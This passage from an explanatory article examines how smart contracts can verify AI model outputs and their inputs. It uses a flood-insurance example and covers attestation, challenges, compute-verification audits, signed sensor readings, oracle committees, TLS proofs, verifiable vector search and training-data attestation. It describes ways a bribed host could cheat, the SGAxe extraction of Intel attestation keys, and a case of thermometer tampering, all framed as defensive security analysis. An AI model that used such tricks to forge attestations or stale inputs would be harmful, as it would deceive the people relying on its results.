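The checks also have to be accurate. If a check detects only half of the false answers it examines, the chance of catching a false answer falls to 2.5%, and the deposit has to exceed 39*g*. If a check wrongly fails one honest answer in 1,000, an honest host that undergoes 50 checks has nearly a 5% chance of losing its deposit.

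Sampling gives the warehouse owner little protection. The bribed host has to cheat only once, on the wet morning, and with 5% sampling it has a 95% chance of going undetected. If the bribe were close to the 50,000 euros that the insurer saves, the deposit would have to be about 950,000 euros to deter cheating. The flood model is small, so re-running every forecast makes more sense.

### Attestation first, challenge later

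Chan and colleagues' design, Optimistic TEE-Rollups, combines attestations, which are available immediately but fail if someone has stolen the chip's key, with challenges, which take days but don't depend on the chip. The user provisionally accepts an attested answer at once. For a set period, anyone can re-run the model and dispute the result. The contract also demands a proof of inference for a random sample of about 1% of answers. A host with a stolen key could still forge an attestation, but it would risk losing its deposit.

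Outsiders may be unable to make that challenge, because they would need to read a question to re-run it, and the design encrypts each question so that only the protected hardware can read it. This wouldn't affect the flood contract, whose readings are public, but private conversations would depend mainly on the random proofs. Those may be rarer than the 1% figure suggests, because the published algorithm applies the 1% draw to a whole batch and then selects one answer from it. With 100 answers in a batch, each has a one in 10,000 chance of selection. If this were the only safeguard, the deposit would have to exceed 9,999*g*.

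Chan and colleagues report 99% of an ordinary service's throughput and an added cost of 7 cents per query, but these results come from simulations. The added cost is slightly higher than the 6.4 cents Solberg estimates for proving a whole 4,096-token request on a different model.

Virani proposes choosing the method for each request according to how much money is at stake, how exposed the request is to attack and how sensitive the data is. Low-risk requests would get only an attestation, while high-risk ones would need a proof. If 40% of requests used attestation, 40% used challenges and 20% used proofs, Virani estimates that average gas costs for a small language model would be 61% lower than if every request used a proof. Several of the paper's figures are projections from earlier work.

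The flood contract could use a similar rule, requiring a full re-run whenever the agency's signed readings are above a certain level. It shouldn't measure risk by the forecast, because a bribed host would post a false low forecast and the rule would then treat that morning as safe.

### Re-running the work outside the host's control

None of these methods shows a regulator whether a company is also running an unapproved model that it never mentions. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, addresses that problem in a design for agreements between rival states:

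1. Devices on the network cables hash all the data entering and leaving each group of AI chips. An inspector receives the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The company must produce the matching data and the details needed to repeat the computation exactly.
3. At least three separately sourced computer systems repeat it in an isolated room on the company's site. The company, the inspector and a third party each trust one of them.
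4. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The company's data and weights do not.

The fast chips that repeat the work never receive the answer the company claimed, so a tampered-with chip can't pass the test by copying it.

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. After 3,000 random checks without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated room with cryptographic proofs. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day, the paper estimates that 100 more GPUs making zkLLM proofs could rule out a false share of more than 0.028%. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests, so an audit like this could expose a large secret project and still miss a few requests that matter a great deal.

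Cankaya expects the system to deter states that want to keep their cheating secret, since a single failed check could expose them. A faulty chip could also cause a failed check, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. The design is a working draft, and some of its parts don't exist yet, such as a hard-wired device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. It relies on guards and inspections to keep the company from bypassing the monitored cables. Those cables are only in data centres that the inspectors know about, so an agreement would need another way to find secret data centres.

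## How can the model's data be shown to be genuine and current?

A re-run or a proof of inference can establish that 0.83 follows from four river levels. The contract also needs evidence of who produced those levels, whether anyone changed them on the way, how old they are and whether they are true. A digital signature shows who produced them and whether anyone changed them. Checking their age takes a signed time and a clock that the host doesn't control. Cryptography can't show whether the levels are true, because a wrong level can have a valid signature.

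### One reading from gauge 3

So far, the water agency has signed the four levels together. An intruder on the agency's network could alter a level before the agency signs it, and a signing key inside each gauge would prevent this. Suppose gauge 3 measures the river every hour, takes an extra reading whenever the water has risen 20 centimetres since the last one, and numbers its readings in order. At 06:00 on 14 March it signs this message:

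| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Gauge | 3 |
| Level | 2.90 m |
| Time | 06:00, 14 March |
| Sequence number | 1,911 |

The host hashes this message and those from the other gauges into the Merkle root that goes in the morning's record, then runs the model. The attestation or proof of inference, which already has to cover that root, must also cover the step that turns "2.90 m" into the number the model uses. When the record reaches the contract at 06:40, the contract compares the signed time with the block's time. The reading is 40 minutes old, within the three-hour limit.

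A bribed host would prefer a lower level, and it has several available:

| What the host submits for gauge 3 | Level | Field that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| This morning's reading with a digit changed | 1.90 m | None alone, but the signature fails |
| This morning's reading from gauge 1 | 2.10 m | Gauge |
| Yesterday's 06:00 reading, number 1,886 | 2.20 m | Time, because it is more than 24 hours old |
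| Today's 04:00 reading, number 1,908 | 2.50 m | Sequence number |

Omitting the newest readings is the hardest of these tricks to stop. The 04:00 reading is 2 hours and 40 minutes old, so it passes the age limit, and cutting off the end of a numbered list leaves no gap in the numbers. The contract can reject number 1,908 only if someone other than the host has already posted to it that 1,911 exists. The agency could post the latest numbers to the contract at six o'clock. With four gauges it might as well post the levels too, but an agency with ten thousand sensors would save a lot by posting a single root. Fixing the hour of the readings in advance would be simpler, but it would exclude the extra readings that a gauge takes while the river is rising.

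The sequence number also helps detect a tampered clock. If someone sets the gauge's clock a day fast on 13 March, the gauge dates a low reading 14 March, and the host can save it for the next morning. The timestamp then looks right, but the sequence number is 25 too low.

A key stored in the gauge is easier to steal, because a metal box on a riverbank is easier to open than a server room. A thief who copies the key can sign any water level. The agency should therefore keep signing the combined readings as well, so that the thief also has to get the false level past the agency's computers.

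### Five reporters and one liar

Most publishers of useful data don't sign it in a form that a smart contract can check, and a contract can't open a web page, so an oracle has to bring the data in. If there is only one oracle, an attacker needs to bribe only one party. Allen and colleagues describe the common remedy, a committee of servers that fetch the data independently, sometimes from different sources, and combine their reports.

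Suppose five reporters each have their own sensor at gauge 3's bridge. Four send 2.88, 2.90, 2.90 and 2.91 metres, and a bribed one sends 1.90. In order, the reports are:

1.90, 2.88, **2.90**, 2.90, 2.91

The median, or middle value, is 2.90, while the average is 2.70. If the liar sends zero instead, the average drops to 2.32 and the median doesn't change. With two liars out of five, the median still can't fall below the lowest honest report, but three liars can set it to any value.

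Working systems often assume fewer dishonest members than this. Allen and colleagues give the example of less than a third of the committee. The members also have to agree on which reports to count, and dishonest members can disrupt that step by telling different members different things.

These limits mean little if the reporters aren't independent. Five servers that copy the same web page will all repeat its mistakes, and one company could run all five under different names. If they all rely on the agency's one gauge, the committee protects the level only from errors or tampering that happen after the gauge reports it.

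### Proving what a website showed

A committee can't check a page that only one person can open. In Allen and colleagues' example, Alice wants to prove to a lender that her bank puts her credit score above 700, without revealing the rest of her credit report. A screenshot wouldn't be enough, because she could easily forge one.

TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, doesn't give Alice the evidence either. Her browser and the bank's server share a secret key, and every message carries a check value calculated from the key and the message. Because Alice has the key, she can calculate a valid check value for a message she has invented.

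The same problem would arise if the water agency showed its levels only to customers who log in. In a toy version of TLS, the key is the pair (7, 4), and the check value of a message *m* is the remainder when 7*m* + 4 is divided by 101. The server sends a level of 29 tenths of a metre with the check value 5, because 7 × 29 + 4 = 207, which leaves a remainder of 5. A customer who knows the key can also calculate the check value for a level of 19, which is 36.

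DECO, a protocol for proving what a website sent, prevents this by splitting the customer's copy of the key:

1. The customer and an oracle jointly set up the connection. The customer ends up with (3, 1) and the oracle with (4, 3), which add up to the server's key.
2. The customer receives 29 and 5 from the server and commits to both.
3. The oracle reveals its share, and they confirm that 5 is the right check value for 29.

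To claim 19, the customer would have to commit to a check value before knowing the whole key, and would have a one in 101 chance of guessing it. Real check values are too long to guess. The customer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the level is above 2.5 metres, and Alice can use one to show only that her score is above 700. TLSNotary, from the Ethereum Foundation, uses the same split-key method.

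Town Crier, an earlier system, keeps the whole key inside a trusted execution environment. The protected program logs in with the user's encrypted password, fetches the page, and produces an attested result. In another variant, the oracle relays and records the traffic between the user and the website. This is faster, but someone who can divert traffic between the oracle and the website can defeat it, so Allen and colleagues prefer the split key when the stakes are high. For heavy computation on private data, they consider trusted hardware the only practical choice today.

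All these methods work with existing websites. A modified version of TLS could sign the data directly, but every website would have to install it. DECO also leaves the contract dependent on the oracle, because only the oracle knows that it kept its share secret until the customer had committed. If the host is the customer and has bribed the oracle, they can forge a proof of any level.

### One stolen key and any number of witnesses

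Town Crier's answers are only as reliable as its hardware. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine using only software (*SGAxe*), years before the attacks with circuit boards. Intel's signing program kept the attestation key in an encrypted file on disk. The group used a flaw in the processor's cache to recover the file's encryption key, then decrypted the file. To show that they could now sign anything, they signed an attestation with the words "This enclave should not be trusted" in place of the program's measurement, and Intel's verification server accepted it as valid.

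They then worked out how this would affect Town Crier, without attacking the live service. Town Crier sends its data to the blockchain from an account whose secret key exists only inside the protected program, and users check an attestation that links the program to the account. An attacker with the stolen attestation key can create a new account, attest that it belongs to a genuine Town Crier program, and send 1.90 from it. Every signature is valid even though the website never sent that number.

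Town Crier guarded against the failure of one machine by letting contracts compare answers from several. But Intel's attestation scheme at the time had an anonymous mode, in which a signature showed only that the chip belonged to a group of millions. In that mode, an attacker with one stolen key could pose as five separate machines and outvote any honest ones, so taking the median would offer no protection. Intel didn't recommend that mode by default, and in the other mode a checker could see that all five attestations came from the same chip. A contract that relies on several machines therefore has to establish that they are separate, and preferably that different people own them.

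### Photographs with a signed history

The insurer might want a vision model to read a photograph of the painted depth board under the bridge. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, gives an image, video or sound file a signed history. A camera that supports it hashes the picture, puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. If somebody alters the water line in the picture without adding such a record, the picture no longer matches its hash.

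Anyone can strip the record from a file, so a missing record is poor evidence of forgery. A valid record doesn't prove what was in front of the lens. A cheat could photograph a print of last summer's low water, and the camera would sign the result with today's date. The contract could require the picture to include a card showing that morning's nonce, but the cheat could hold the card in front of the print.

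### Documents the model looks up

Many language models search a collection of documents before they answer. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant searches the water agency's maintenance notices. In notice 212, from 12 March, the agency warns that gauge 2 is reading low. The warehouse owner could use this notice to challenge a low forecast, so the insurer would like the host to leave it out.

An authenticated database makes this detectable. The agency sorts its notices by number, builds a Merkle tree over them, and signs the root with a version number and a date. An inclusion proof can then show that notice 212 is in the collection. If it is absent, the host can show this by proving that 211 and 213 are adjacent in the tree, because the notices are sorted.

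The host can still use the 1 March version, which has a genuine signature and doesn't contain notice 212. The checker therefore has to get the latest version number from the agency or a transparency log. Alternatively, the agency can sign a root every day, even when nothing has changed, and checkers can reject any root more than a day old.

The assistant searches by meaning, which is harder than finding notice 212 by its number. *Vector search* turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Documents on similar subjects get similar lists. The search turns the question into a list in the same way and returns the documents whose lists are closest to it. Comparing the question with every document in a large collection would take too long, so search programs take shortcuts, and a dishonest host can take more of them than it should.

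*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a search over documents grouped into clusters was done correctly. The provider commits to each version of the collection and answers questions as usual. If a user challenges an answer, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the published search procedure on the committed version. This lets the user detect skipped steps and altered rankings. To detect a stale version, the user must also know which version is current, which Qiu and colleagues leave to signed bulletins or transparency logs.

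Searching by cluster can miss the best match. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and one cluster contains 1, 2 and 3 while another contains 5.2, 8 and 9. A question at 4.5 is closer to the first cluster's centre, 2, than to the second's, 7.4, so the program searches the first cluster and returns 3, although 5.2 is nearer. On a standard collection of a million image descriptions, one search setting found the true nearest item 45% of the time and took 6.4 seconds to prove. A more thorough setting found it 50% of the time and took 29 seconds to prove. The prover ran on a server with 256 processor cores.

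Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, produce proofs for a more accurate kind of search, which follows links from document to document and gets closer to the question at each step. The route depends on the question, but a proof system needs a calculation of fixed shape. They therefore rearranged the search into a fixed number of steps and moved the work that depends on the size of the collection into a preparation stage. On the same million items, a proof took 0.8 seconds to make and 40 milliseconds to check, and was 16.5 kilobytes long. With 100 million items, making a proof took 2.0 seconds. On each of the six collections they tested, at least one practical setting found the true nearest item more than 90% of the time.

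These overheads are low enough for everyday use, but the proof applies only to the index (the embeddings and links) that the provider committed to. Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the index is well made. A host that builds its own could include notice 212 but give it no incoming links, so that a correct search would never reach it. Neither system proves that the question was converted into numbers correctly, so the host could also run a valid search for the wrong thing. Ruling this out requires a proof of inference for the embedding model. The proof or attestation for the final answer must also cover the retrieved documents as part of the input, or the host could find notice 212 and not pass it on.

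### The data behind the weights

The same questions apply to training data. Suppose the research firm trained its flood model mainly on records from the richer city upstream. An owner might want to know what share of the records came from the warehouse's district, but the firm may not be allowed to publish them.

*PAL\*M* uses trusted hardware to attest such facts. Approved software reads the dataset, calculates the distribution, and reports it with a hash of the data. Another attestation can link the same data to the trained weights, and a third can link the weights to an answer. The owner could then learn that 4% of the records behind a forecast came from the district, without seeing any of them.

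Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk, where the host can change them between one reading and the next. It therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would give an ordinary running hash a different result every time. *PAL*M* instead multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With three records whose hashes are 3, 5 and 7, and a prime of 11:

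3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which leaves 6

The order makes no difference. If the host replaces the last record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 120, which leaves a remainder of 10. If it supplies the first record twice, the product is 315, which leaves a remainder of 7. The software also hashes each record's position with its contents, so the host can't supply record 9 in place of record 5.

This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, which matters only when the rest of the work is quick. Training GPT-2 on a large collection of books took 425 minutes instead of 401, or 6% longer. Fine-tuning three larger models took about 1 to 2% longer. Calculating how a property was distributed across the book collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. The paper gives this as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. When the data fitted in protected memory, the extra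 time was negligible in all these tasks.

*PAL*M* does not cover physical attacks, so a firm that extracted the key from its own chip could attest to a dataset it never used. Zero-knowledge proofs of training don't depend on hardware in this way, but they are much slower. *PAL*M* cites a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG11, an image-recognition network from 2014. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that another system takes about 250 seconds to prove each step of fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving even a short run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days.

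Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of training steps. Before training, the developer posts one hash to a public ledger, covering the model's design, the Merkle root of the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the developer commits to intermediate values at every step, while devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that the committed data and weights produce the committed values. Because the dataset's root is already on the ledger, the developer can't invent a cleaner dataset afterwards.

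They estimate this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests. The estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs. Nobody has built the whole system, and the group expects a working prototype to take about three years. It lists thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, both of which are important in today's leading models.

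Random checks can miss small amounts of tampering. If a developer used secret data in 0.1% of the steps, checking 100 steps would catch it only about 10% of the time. If somebody had put false flood records in the dataset before the firm committed to it, every step would pass the check.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

A sensor's reading can be wrong, and a signature cannot correct the error. People who build smart contracts call this the oracle problem.

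On 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport jumped in the evening and quickly fell again. Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, was taking bets on the day's temperature in Paris. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the site had put the chance of passing a particular temperature at under 1%, and that an unknown user won around $34,000, which other bettors lost. Betting volume on each day was more than double the usual level, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

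Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the station and its data and told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The claim that a hairdryer was used comes from a social media post. The reports describe the tampering as suspected, and nobody has yet been proved responsible. If someone did warm the sensor, it correctly measured the air around it. A sensor with a built-in signing key would still have signed the misleading temperature, and a committee of oracles would have delivered it unchanged.

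In August, Kalshi, another betting site, agreed to settle some of its weather markets using data from The Weather Company. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) says people have little control over the weather, which makes inside knowledge harder to exploit. But the Paris bettor would have needed to control only the air around a thermometer. Customers in those markets now depend on The Weather Company to notice when a reading is wrong.

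The flood contract is vulnerable in the same way, since lifting a sensor out of the water is easier than forging a signature, and 50,000 euros is more than the Paris bettor won. Five independent sensors at the bridge would make tampering harder, because a cheat would have to interfere with three to control the median. The contract could also compare gauge 3 with its neighbours. On 14 March, gauge 2 shows 2.40 metres and gauge 4 shows 3.10, so 1.90 at gauge 3 looks suspicious. The contract would catch that reading if it held the payment and called an adjuster whenever a gauge was more than 30 centimetres outside its neighbours' range.

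A careful cheat could lower the reading to 2.15 metres without exceeding the limit, and that might bring the forecast below 0.8. A stricter limit would catch more cheating but also stop honest payments, because a blocked culvert or sudden storm can raise the river at one gauge and not at the next. The insurer and the owner can use old flood records to choose a limit, but someone may still have to check the river in person when conditions are unusual.
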